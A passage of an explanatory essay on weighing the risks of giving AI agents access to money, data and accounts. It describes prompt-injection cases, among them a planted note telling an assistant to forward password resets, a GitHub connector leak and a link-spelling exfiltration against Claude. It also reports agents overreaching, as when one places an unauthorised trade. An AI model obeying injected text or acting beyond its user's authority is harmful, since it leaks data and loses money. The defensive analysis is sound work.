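# Judging what could go wrong before giving an AI agent access to money, data or accounts

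## What an agent is given and how a loss can arise

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions on a person's behalf, such as sending a message, buying a ticket or deleting a file. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes replies, an agent can also send them. To take these actions, it needs access to its user's money, data or accounts. Each decision to give it such access is a grant, and the grant's scope is the set of actions and data it technically allows. The scope can be much wider than the user intended. For example, a person who wants help with a few invoices may hand over a login that also lets the agent empty the account.

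People already commonly give agents their personal and work passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity from NIST, the US standards institute. To judge beforehand what could go wrong, whoever grants access needs to know some facts about how agents work.

### How an agent acts

A typical agent has a language model, tools, outside sources of data, a memory and some way of planning, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber-security agencies. The tools let the agent act. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that a tool is often a wrapper around a service's existing programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs send the service requests. The wrapper comes with a written description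 of what the tool does and what inputs it takes.

Suppose a user types "pay the printer's invoice". The model receives those words along with descriptions of the available tools, and generates a request that names one tool and its inputs, such as an inbox search for "invoice". Ordinary software runs the search and returns the emails to the model as text. The model then generates a request for the payment tool, with an amount and an account number copied from one of the emails. The loop continues until the model generates a final answer instead of another request. The user doesn't have to review any of these steps unless a developer has built in a pause for review.

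At the payment step, the tool presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that shows the bank the request has the customer's authority. The bank checks the credential but cannot see the email, the instruction or the model's reasoning, so the payment looks much like any other by that customer. Companies "may struggle to distinguish an agent from a human", as NIST puts it, especially when the user has shared a login. South adds that services often log an agent's request exactly as they log the user's own, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. Some agents instead use a web browser as a person would, which bypasses the controls that services have built into their APIs.

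An agent's instructions can also leave more to interpret than a click on a button marked "Pay $120" in older software. The agent may receive a forwarded email thread and the words "sort this out", and the model has to infer from that material both the task and how much authority comes with it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a credential that would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent acts for and what that person has permitted. Several vendors sell companies identity systems for agents, but these systems work together poorly. Common practice is still some way off. The project page for *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, run by NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), shows that the centre is still collecting comments. A private user does best to assume that records will show the agent's actions as the user's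 own.

### Money, data, accounts, and the keys to them

Money, data and accounts expose their owner to different losses. An agent given money can spend or transfer it, and the direct loss is financial, roughly limited by the balance or credit limit. An agent given data can read it and sometimes alter or delete it. The owner can suffer a loss even when nothing is missing, because a stranger may have copied a confidential file. An agent given an account can act under the user's name, which may include changing the settings and locking the user out. One login often gives all three kinds of access. For example, an online bank login typically allows the agent to view statements, move money and change the contact address.

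*Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that many services reset passwords by email. Anyone who controls an inbox can therefore request a reset, intercept the message and take over the other account. Giving an agent access to email for help with correspondence may also give it access to every account that uses the address for recovery.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In their hypothetical example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts because narrower access would be inconvenient. An attacker breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the trusted agent's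 identity.

How much a grant of access exposes also depends on the credential. The crudest choice is the user's own password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a technical standard for giving one program limited access to another service, lists the problems with sharing a password. The outside program has to store the password for later use, typically as readable text. It gets overly broad access, and the user can't limit how long the access lasts or which part of the account it covers. To shut out one program, the user must change the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any company holding the password exposes everything the password protects.

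OAuth gives a third party an access token instead of the user's password. The token is a string of characters that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing company to print pictures she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing company a token for the photos, so the company never learns her password. An email agent can get access the same way, and if the email provider's permissions are specific enough, the token can let the agent read email without letting it send any.

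A token that permits payments works for the wrong payment as well as the right one. Tokens can also leak. NIST notes that anyone who gets hold of an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and that keys and tokens often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that OAuth fits agents poorly because its designers assumed a human would be close at hand, while agents act long after the user has gone and call one service after another. The paper argues that applying the standard to agents unchanged leads either to an agent that replays the user's own token or to a permanent key with far too much access. An "Allow" button doesn't show that the access being granted is narrow, so the user has to read the scope.

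### Four sources of loss

The simplest source of loss is a mistake. The agent tries to do what the user asked but gets it wrong, for instance by paying $1,200 on an invoice for $120.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or would have authorised. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a mild case, in which an assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. Overreach differs from a mistake in that the task may still succeed, so there is no failed booking or unpaid bill to alert the user to the problem. Neither requires malicious intent. Jake Williams, an analyst who spoke to Scripps News, describes a "rogue" agent as one that carries out its task in a way its developer did not anticipate.

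In practice, the two overlap. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a user who tells an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads the parameters, places a leveraged bet the user never authorised, and loses the money. Lichtenberg quotes a report by FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, which warns about such unauthorised actions, where agents act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

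In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in something the agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. This works because emails and web pages enter the model's input as text alongside the user's request, and the model may treat a sentence in any of them as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need a password, only a way to get text to the agent. If the agent reads email, knowing the address is enough. *Agentic Email* reproduces an example by the programmer Simon Willison, in which a friendly note to "Simon's assistant" claims that Simon wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from his inbox.

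Finally, the company that runs the agent may keep or leak the data the agent handles. A designer's client contracts might stay on the company's servers for months and be exposed in a breach. An agent that reads a file usually sends the text to a model on someone else's computers, and South lists the leakage of sensitive data to the model among the risks particular to agents. This loss can occur even when the agent does everything its user wanted, so a better model, though it would make fewer mistakes, would not protect against a careless company. Even a scrupulous company can run an agent that makes mistakes, such as paying the wrong person.

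### Describing a loss

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. It depends on who loses the money as well as how much is lost. A $5,000 loss that a large firm would barely notice could leave a self-employed person unable to pay rent.

Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens over a stated amount of use. Suppose an agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong payment in 120 is then 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11 percent. This formula does not fit attacks well, because an attacker who finds wording that works can send it again.

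*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), places the severity of failure under a task's "criticality" and the probability of success under its "uncertainty". A task can be high on one and low on the other, as when a very reliable agent looks after someone's savings.

An action's reversibility depends on whether anyone can undo it, who can do so, how much money or effort that takes, and how long they have. A payment that a stranger may choose to refund is less reversible than an edit the user can undo with a button. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. They want stricter controls on sending and deleting because those actions are irreversible.

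An external effect is an effect on people or systems other than the user. Sending a message has an external effect, and so did the gym booking, because an uninvolved customer dropped off the waiting list. External effects are often hard to reverse because the user does not control what other people have already read or done.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare in agents' work overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent and through its API. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of actions had irreversible consequences, such as messages to outside recipients. But software engineering dominates that sample. Messages and payments to outsiders are a large part of the job for an agent that answers letters and pays bills,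 so the overall figure is a poor guide to that agent's risks.

### An invented example: the freelance designer

The following case is invented so that different methods can be applied to the same facts. A freelance designer wants an agent to sort her email and pay about ten invoices a month, averaging $120. She has $18,000 in the bank and a card with a $5,000 limit. She can reset her other passwords through her email. Her cloud drive holds confidential client files, and she can restore anything deleted from it for 30 days. The agent's setup screen shows a request for full access to her bank account, card, email and drive.

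The agent handles about $1,200 in invoices a month, but the bank account and card together give it access to $23,000, more than nineteen months' worth. The job has no obvious need for the drive.

Her possible losses differ in kind as well as size. If the agent pays a $120 invoice twice, the harm is small, and a decent supplier will return the money. If it deletes a client's folder, the harm could be serious, but she can restore the folder herself if she notices within 30 days. If it sends the same folder to a stranger, she still has the files but can't get the copy back, and the clients suffer along with her. If someone uses her inbox to reset her other passwords, the damage spreads to accounts that did not appear on the setup screen.

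There are four views of how she should decide. The first is that she can ask herself what the worst outcome she considers plausible would be, and whether she could live with it. The second is that she should count the kinds of access the agent would hold at the same time and refuse certain dangerous combinations, even if each kind looks harmless alone. The third, held by security specialists, is that she should write a threat model, which sets down what she wants to protect, the ways it could be harmed and what she will do about each of them. The fourth is that she should set the permissions so that she could bear the largest possible loss, whether or not she has thought of how it would happen.

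## The view that a person can judge the worst outcome for themselves

Anyone can ask "what is the worst that could happen, and could I live with it?" before clicking "Allow". Asking takes a minute, costs nothing and doesn't require understanding the software. Informal questions like this are personal tests. The best argument for relying on them is that users know things about their own lives that nobody else does. The designer knows whether she has savings elsewhere, and which clients would laugh off a clumsy email and which would leave, while a security consultant or her bank would have to ask her.

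Outsiders seem to guess such preferences badly from a profile alone. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether language models could predict how 1,000 people had answered questions about sharing data with chatbots and agents. Each model received facts about a person, such as their past use of AI and their stated attitudes to privacy. The best of nine models matched the person's answer 40.4 percent of the time. This beats random guessing, since most of the questions offered four or five answers, but it is far too inaccurate to let a model decide for anyone.

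In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a model to predict whether people would always or never share a given piece of data. Without a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9 percent of the time. Guessing "share" every time would have scored about 69 percent, because people chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. With a person's earlier decisions, accuracy rose to 85.1 percent, although the researchers had left out every answer in which someone wanted to be asked again. People's preferences therefore look fairly stable, but an outsider has to learn them from the person's own choices.

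In the same study, participants split almost evenly over sharing account credentials and disagreed nearly as much about bank details, but nearly all made the same choice about their music listening history. A single rule about credentials would have gone against the wishes of about half of them, which is a reason to distrust rules meant for everyone.

### The tests people use

In the thread *How much do you trust AI agents?*, Nika asked other users of Product Hunt, a site where developers launch software, what they would refuse to hand over to an agent. Many who replied build software, and some build agents, so the thread shows which tests people use but not how common each one is.

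Nika advises imagining the worst possible outcome and asking how much harm it could do. This measures severity, but only for the outcomes that come to mind, and someone in a hurry may think of just one or two.

Others ask whether they could undo a mistake. One person in the thread lets agents schedule meetings and summarise documents, but won't let them move money or delete data because there is "no undo button". Nika replied that the extent of the harm matters too, and a permanent mistake can indeed do less harm than one that can be partly undone. A $5 tip to the wrong person may be gone for good, but the loss is small. If an agent takes a shop's website offline on the busiest day of the year, the owner can restore the site but not the lost sales.

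One test for money is to risk only what one can afford to lose, which depends on the person's own means. Nika would consider setting aside "an amount I'm willing to lose", and another user would allow only a capped "burner" sum. The test works for money because people can set aside a small part of it, which they can't do with their reputation. The limit can also change. Elsewhere in the thread, Nika refuses to let an agent have even a penny. And unless the user puts the sum in a separate account or on a separate card, nothing enforces the limit.

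Letting an agent read but not write is a simpler rule because it depends on the type of access and requires no estimate of the loss. One user in Nika's thread lets agents read financial accounts but never change them. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of when people hand a task to an agent and when they do it themselves, treats reading as low in consequence and reversible, and deletion as destructive. That is right about damage to files, but reading can also leak a secret, which nobody can reverse. *Entries for March 7, 2026* (2026), a set of blog notes on agents, has a stricter rule that accounts for leaks. The agent may read only "stuff that will be ok if it leaks", and may write only where someone can undo the change.

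A user can let an agent draft emails but not send them, because only sending has external effects. On the forum Hacker News, buremba recommends that an agent write the email and give its user a link to the draft. The user then has to read each message before sending it, which uses up some of the time the agent saves.

Some people compare the agent to a new assistant. One of them, in Nika's thread, recommends treating agents like "talented interns (not managers)". The comparison lets people judge how much trust the agent has earned by using what most of them already know about handing work to a newcomer. *Entries for March 7, 2026* suggests giving the agent its own accounts and keeping it away from the main email address and credit cards, much as an employer would with a new hire. But the comparison is misleading about attacks. An intern who received an email asking for the boss's password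 resets would probably check with the boss, whereas an agent may forward them without checking.

Finally, a user can first limit an agent to actions they can recover from and add permissions gradually, as buremba would. The resulting track record is useful for finding common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If an agent gets one payment in fifty wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of thirty correct payments in a row is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent. The designer has ten invoices a month, so she could easily see three months without an error and conclude that the agent is reliable. A trial reveals even less about attacks, since nobody may have attempted one yet.

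### The bearable-loss rule and maximin

Behind most of these tests is a simple decision rule: grant the access if the worst plausible outcome is bearable. To state it more exactly, let P be the set of outcomes that the person regards as realistic, L(o) the loss in outcome o, and B the largest loss the person could bear. The person grants the access if

max L(o) ≤ B, taken over every outcome o in P.

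The argument from private knowledge applies to B and largely to L, because the user knows best how much a given loss would hurt. It doesn't apply to P, because which outcomes are realistic depends on how agents, attackers and banks behave, and users have no special insight into that. Research on whether people overlook failures is therefore directly relevant to how far they can rely on this rule.

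Two people with the same rule can make opposite decisions if they disagree about P. One user in Nika's thread gives an agent access to email, social media, files and a browser, and had the agent post the comment explaining why. He thinks the catastrophes that worry other people don't happen with proper guardrails, and that the usual failure is something dull, like a meeting at the wrong time. Someone equally cautious about money could refuse all of this access only because they consider a drained bank account realistic.

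Other people accept a risk that the rule seems to forbid. Brandon Wang uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, formerly called Clawdbot, that runs on a person's own computer. *OpenClaw is a Security Nightmare Dressed Up as a Daydream*, a blog post from the software vendor Composio, quotes him as saying that the agent can read his text messages, including login codes, and could "in theory" drain his bank account, which makes him uncomfortable. Wang's own post, *A sane but extremely bull case on OpenClaw (Clawdbot)*, criticises people who run the agent with unlimited permissions on their main computers, but also argues that those who dismiss it are missing something real. He may consider the theft too far-fetched to count, or he may think the benefits are worth the risk. The bearable-loss rule leaves out benefits, so it can't account for the second reason.

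Maximin, a rule from decision theory, is also based only on worst cases. A person who follows it compares the worst result of each option and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Under the bearable-loss rule, the person instead compares one option's worst result with a fixed limit.

Suppose the designer thinks the agent could at worst misdirect $360, while paying the invoices herself could at worst lead to a $50 late fee. Under maximin, she refuses the agent, however many hours it would save her, because $50 is less than $360. Under the bearable-loss rule, she can accept the agent because she could cope with losing $360. This informal rule is more sensible here, because strict maximin would rule out almost any convenience that made the worst case slightly worse.

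Maximin works better than the bearable-loss rule when refusing is also dangerous. Someone too ill to manage their own bills could lose their home if nobody pays the rent. An agent might lose their savings, which they also couldn't bear. Under the bearable-loss rule they would refuse, because the rule leaves out what happens without the agent. Under maximin they would compare the two disasters and accept if losing the home is worse. Anyone using the personal test should therefore also ask what the worst outcome of refusing would be.

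Unlike a calculation of expected loss, neither rule accounts for likelihood. The bearable-loss rule also covers only one grant at a time. Ten grants that each put $500 at risk may all pass, even if the user could not bear to lose $5,000, and one compromised inbox might expose all ten. A developer in Nika's thread has a similar worry about a single job, where "50 small reasonable-looking decisions" add up to a result nobody wanted. B is also only the user's own limit. If a designer's client files leak, her clients suffer a loss that she had no right to accept for them.

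### How people decide in practice

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study from Virginia Tech, examined which of an agent's actions people want to control. Twenty computer science undergraduates each did five tasks with OpenClaw, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The average ratings were as follows.

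| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with email, where their demand for approval was by far the highest. The researchers designed the submission check to have the highest stakes, yet its scores were similar to those of the easy tasks. They suggest that students cared less about the stakes alone than about whether an action was irreversible and visible to someone else. In the submission task, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before acting on it, but in the email task the agent sent the message without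 a preview.

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action because they would not have authorised it, even if the agent did it well. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking. One admitted having told it to send the message, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. That student's regret came from wanting to make the final decision rather than from a misread instruction.

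The study fits the personal tests well. Someone who let the agent write drafts but not send them would have avoided the regret, and the students' ratings tracked whether an action could be reversed and whether it had external effects, which several of the tests measure. But most of the ratings came after the agent had acted, so they show that people can recognise an unwelcome action after it has happened, which is easier than predicting it before granting access.

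The main finding also depends on a single email task. The students did all the tasks in the same order, so the email always came second, and it differed from the other tasks in several ways. Its output also received the lowest rating for success, so weaker writing may explain some of the lost trust. The researchers acknowledge that the students were partly reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sends messages without showing them first. The sample was also narrow, with 20 computer science students from one university, although the researchers expect less technical users to be at least as cautious.

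For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents at work and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 98.1 percent said they were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Clear limits on scope made 81.3 percent more willing to grant access. If a request involved deleting files, 69.2 percent were less willing, and 67.3 percent were less willing if it didn't fit the task.

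Many also had absolute limits. 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 58.9 percent said the same of email or other personal information. Only 23.4 percent ruled out deletion, perhaps because programmers usually keep backups. One interviewee, who was wary of deletion requests, relied on backups and on Git, a system that stores earlier versions of files.

These practitioners seem to use much the same tests as the people on Product Hunt, and the interviews reveal a weakness in those tests. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding of what agents do as partial or absent. In the survey, 73 percent claimed to understand fully, though Salerno and colleagues warn that people tend to overrate their understanding. One interviewee had a single project in mind when giving an agent access to a whole workspace, and the agent changed other projects as well.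 All of this is self-reported by volunteers, mostly about coding, so it is weaker evidence of how they act or how a private user would treat a bank account.

People may also be less strict about a specific request than about a general category. Wu and colleagues asked 203 American adults to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about particular tasks, choosing to always share the data, share it this once, refuse this once, or never share it. On average, they chose "always share" for 22.2 percent of financial data and 55.6 percent of entertainment data. For an email tool in a work setting, only 10.4 percent of the answers were "never".

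That is far below the 58.9 percent of practitioners who would never share email or other personal information. The two studies questioned different people about different kinds of agent, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone breaks their own rules. But a person who rules out sharing email in general might still agree when an assistant needs one message to book a flight. Flemings and Annavaram also found that people's stated attitudes to privacy could differ from what they chose to share.

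Wu and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which data a task needed. They included requests for unnecessary data in a quarter of the permission questions and warned participants to watch for them. All but 3 percent of participants shared unnecessary data at least once. When people wrongly believed that a task needed the data, they shared it about 78 percent of the time. Even when they recognised that the data was unnecessary, they shared it in more than a third of cases.

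Much of this oversharing was probably harmless. People readily shared the name of a workspace, for instance, but often withheld a social security number even when the task required it. This suggests they were judging how much a leak would hurt, as the personal tests recommend, and thinking less about whether the agent needed the data. But the choices were hypothetical, so people might be more careful with real data, or might rush because they want the job done.

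Other research suggests that fear of a bad outcome is only part of the decision. *Delegating or Doing?* describes an earlier framework in which willingness to delegate depends on motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, and is most closely related to trust. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents. People who trusted the agent more, or expected to save money, were keener to hand over the task. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

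The respondents were relatively willing to delegate communication, but in their written answers many wanted a person to keep some oversight or the final say while the agent did much of the work. This is consistent with the students' reaction to the email. A rule that lets the agent draft messages but not send them would meet both wishes.

### The designer's answer

The designer asks herself what the worst outcome would be. She imagines the agent paying a $120 invoice two or three times, which would cost her a few hundred dollars, or sending a client an embarrassing email. She could live with either, so under the bearable-loss rule she approves the whole request on the setup screen.

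Had she used a different test, she might have granted much less.

| Test | What she would allow |
|---|---|
| Imagine the worst outcome | Everything on the setup screen |
| Ask whether she can undo it | Edits to the drive, where she can restore deleted files for 30 days, but no sending or paying |
| Risk only what she can afford to lose | Payments from a separate balance, perhaps $1,200 for a month's invoices |
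| Read but not write | Reading her email, bank statements and client files, but not sorting the email or paying anyone |
| Draft but not send | Sorted email, draft replies and prepared payments that she approves herself |
| Treat it as a new assistant | Its own email address and a card with a low limit |
| Start small and widen | Invoices from one regular supplier for the first few months |

Read-only access would be a poor choice for her, since it stops the agent from doing the job and still exposes the client files. Having the agent prepare drafts for her to approve suits her better. She has only about ten invoices a month, so approving each payment would take little time, though reviewing the email could take longer.

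Both outcomes she imagined, a bad payment and a bad reply, are failures of the job itself. She didn't think of a stranger using her inbox to reset her other passwords, or copying the files on her drive. Nothing about sorting email or paying invoices would have reminded her of the drive.

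## The view that dangerous combinations of access should be counted

The designer approved the whole setup screen because she could bear the two bad outcomes she thought of. Some security specialists would say she didn't need to think of any, because certain kinds of access are dangerous together whatever the task. She would only need to check which kinds the agent would hold at the same time. She can work out whether strangers can get text to the agent, or whether it can send anything out, even if she has never heard of prompt injection. The check also covers everything connected to the agent together, whereas the bearable-loss rule is applied to one grant at a time.

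### The lethal trifecta

The best-known version of this view comes from Simon Willison, who also wrote the fake note to "Simon's assistant". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of external communication that could be used to send data out.

Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could control. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents do, classifies actions within a single email program differently. It treats reading the contacts or the user's own drafts as trusted, but reading emails and attachments as untrusted, since outsiders may have written them.

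A theft needs all three properties. Suppose an attacker emails the designer, telling her agent to find the latest client contract and forward it to a certain address. The agent reads the email (untrusted content), opens the contract (private data) and sends it out. If the agent never reads email from strangers, the instruction doesn't reach the model. If it can't open anything private, it may obey, but it has nothing private to send. If it can't send anything, it may open the contract and even quote it to the designer, but the attacker gets nothing.

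Willison prefers removing a property to filtering out attacks, because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from anyone else's. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, since there are endless ways to word a malicious instruction. An agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, however the instruction is worded, so a user who removes the tool doesn't need to estimate how easily someone could fool the model.

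People can assemble the trifecta without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to add email one week and a cloud drive the next, and each addition may look harmless. A single connector can also supply all three parts. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), a collection of his notes, Willison describes how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner attacked the official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. They posted a request in a public project, asking for a list of everything else its author was working on. When the author told an agent to look at the project's open requests, the agent also read the author's private projects and published their names.

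The ability to send is the hardest of the three to recognise. An agent that can open web pages can leak data by adding a client's name to the end of an address on an attacker's server, which records the address. Anthropic had tried to prevent this by limiting which addresses its Claude chatbot could open, but Willison reported in July 2026 that Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter and a notice claiming that AI assistants had to spell out their user's name to get in. By following the links, Claude gave away the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap, but before then a careful user could easily have counted the chatbot as unable to send anything.

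### The Agents Rule of Two

The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker may instead want the agent to take an action. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta*, a post from a company that sells monitoring for agents, gives the hypothetical example of an insurer whose agent reads claims and can issue payouts. Someone files a claim with hidden instructions to pay €4,800 into a particular account, and the agent pays. The insurer loses money, although no private data has leaked. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) similarly states that a prompt injection does real harm either by moving private data to an unauthorised destination or by triggering an action the agent should not have been able to take.

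Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published four months after Willison's post, covers both kinds of harm. It also has three properties, but defines them more broadly:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs (U).
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data (S).
- The agent can change state or communicate externally (C).

Changing state means altering something, for example by moving money or deleting a file. Let each letter equal 1 if the agent has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The agent may act on its own only if

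U + S + C ≤ 2 within one session.

An agent that needs all three properties at once must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Meta adapted the idea from a 2019 rule for programmers working on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. That rule allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

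The insurer's agent breaks Meta's rule because it reads documents from outsiders, has access to the payment system and moves money. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule's coverage of changes of state because he thought the one problem with his own trifecta was its focus on data theft. Meta's rule also gives people an option when they need all the properties, whereas Willison simply advised users to avoid the combination.

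The limit applies to a session, which ends when the agent restarts with none of the earlier text in the model's input. A user can therefore split up a job. In one of Meta's examples, an agent does online research without access to private data, then gives up outside communication before opening internal systems.

This separation is easy to undo by accident. Suppose one session reads the designer's invoices and saves the amounts and account numbers in a file, and a second session uses that file to make payments. The second session never opens an email, but it still reads text that outsiders wrote. An agent's memory can cause the same problem. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that an instruction planted in memory survives a restart and takes effect every time the agent loads it.

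### Objections to the two rules

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He saw no tidy solution, because an exception for that pair would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that S includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without S can therefore make changes and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

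Ayzenberg's reply saves the rule but makes it harder to apply, because the user now has to decide which systems are sensitive. A designer might not count her public social media account as sensitive because it contains no secrets, but an attacker could use the agent to insult her clients from it. She would have to imagine such an outcome to see that the account is sensitive, and the count was supposed to make that unnecessary.

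An agent that can neither send nor change anything can still mislead its user. Meta acknowledges that a prompt injection may put false information into the agent's answer, but classes this as a less serious consequence. But for someone who pays bills from the agent's summary, a false account number could be as costly as direct theft.

Untrusted content is difficult to remove from email. Meta suggests that an email agent could read only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. But an attacker can take over a friend's account, and friends forward things that other people wrote. Willison considers exposure to untrusted content hard to remove because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. In comments on Meta's post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asks how anyone would separate untrusted spam from private email when both arrive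 in the same inbox.

Meta says that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, so developers should use several layers of protection. For email, it is probably more sensible to treat every message as untrusted and restrict another part of the agent's access. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises against giving privileged tools to a model that processes email from outsiders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

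A more practical complaint is that nearly every useful assistant has all three properties. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 agents and found the trifecta in almost all of them. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) puts the share at 98 percent, with no exceptions in eight of the ten classes of agent. Adversa AI, which hosts the Risk Quadrant report, is a security vendor with an interest in alarming results, but the figure is still believable because people mostly want agents that know their affairs, take in outside information and act on it. McKerchar calls the combination "the architectural cost of usefulness" and says trials have failed when companies restricted their agents too much. One user in the Hacker News discussion *New prompt injection papers* (2025) doubts that most people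 would get much value from a model with only two of the properties.

A test that 98 out of 100 agents fail is little help in choosing between them. It is more useful for deciding how to set one up, since an agent doesn't have to be connected to everything it is able to use. Some products now include a setting that limits these connections. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available for personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker, but injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. The mode also makes ChatGPT less useful. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, recommends it not for everyone but for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle.

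Better models could weaken the case for counting. Meta intended its rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Willison reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's recent models in a test the company commissioned in July 2026, which used a coding tool with automated review. He still wants more independent confirmation.

Neither rule covers mistakes or overreach when there is no attacker. Suppose an agent reads only the designer's own typed instructions but can reach her bank account and make payments. It has two of Meta's three properties, so the rule lets it act alone. It could still pay the wrong amount or settle a bill she was disputing. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its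 task requires. Willison also treats accidental damage as a separate problem, and worries about it less than prompt injection. Someone who only counts properties therefore gets no warning about a wrong payment, which was the first risk the designer thought of.

### Counting the designer's access

The designer's grant has all three properties under both rules. Her inbox, bank statements and client files are private. Anyone with her email address can get text to the agent, and her invoices come from outside too. The agent can send email and make payments. A stranger's email could therefore make the agent hand over client files or password resets. She had missed this danger, but by counting the properties she can see that the combination is dangerous without thinking of either attack. Counting takes her about as long as asking what the worst outcome would be.

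She doesn't learn how much she could lose, however. The count would be the same if she had $50 in the bank instead of $18,000.

She can start by refusing access to the drive, which protects her files there without giving up anything useful. But this doesn't remove the private-data property, because her inbox is private too. She could also ask suppliers to write to a new address used only for invoices, and give the agent that mailbox instead of her main one. The agent then couldn't read her password resets or client letters. She would lose the email sorting, which was half of what she wanted, and Meta's rule would still require supervision for payments because her bank account is a sensitive system.

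She could instead try to remove untrusted content by having the agent read only messages from clients and suppliers on a list. Enquiries from new clients would then sit unsorted, and a freelancer could lose work as a result. An attacker who took over a supplier's email account could still reach the agent.

Restricting what the agent can send or change would preserve most of its usefulness. The result would be much the same as with the "draft but not send" test, and she would again have to spend time approving replies and payments. Meta describes a similar arrangement for its email agent, which may send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Strictly speaking, sorting email also changes state, so the designer could allow the agent to move messages between folders, which she can reverse, but not to delete or forward them.

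The count also gives the designer a reason to look for less obvious ways the agent could send data out, such as opening web pages or creating sharing links, and the agent should not be able to do either. Drafts can leak data too. Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its own user without approval. An attacker could make it include images stored on an outside server, and when the user opened the email, the request for the images could pass on links to the user's files. The designer should therefore view the agent's drafts as plain text. She also needs to compare the account number on every prepared payment with one she already has for the supplier, because a payment could still be based on a fake invoice.

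## The view that the task needs a threat model

By counting her access, the designer learned that the combination was dangerous, but not how she could lose something. To find out, security specialists would have her write a threat model. Most people who write threat models do so for software they are building. But *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a joint statement by practitioners, gives "You" as the answer to who should do it.

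### The four questions

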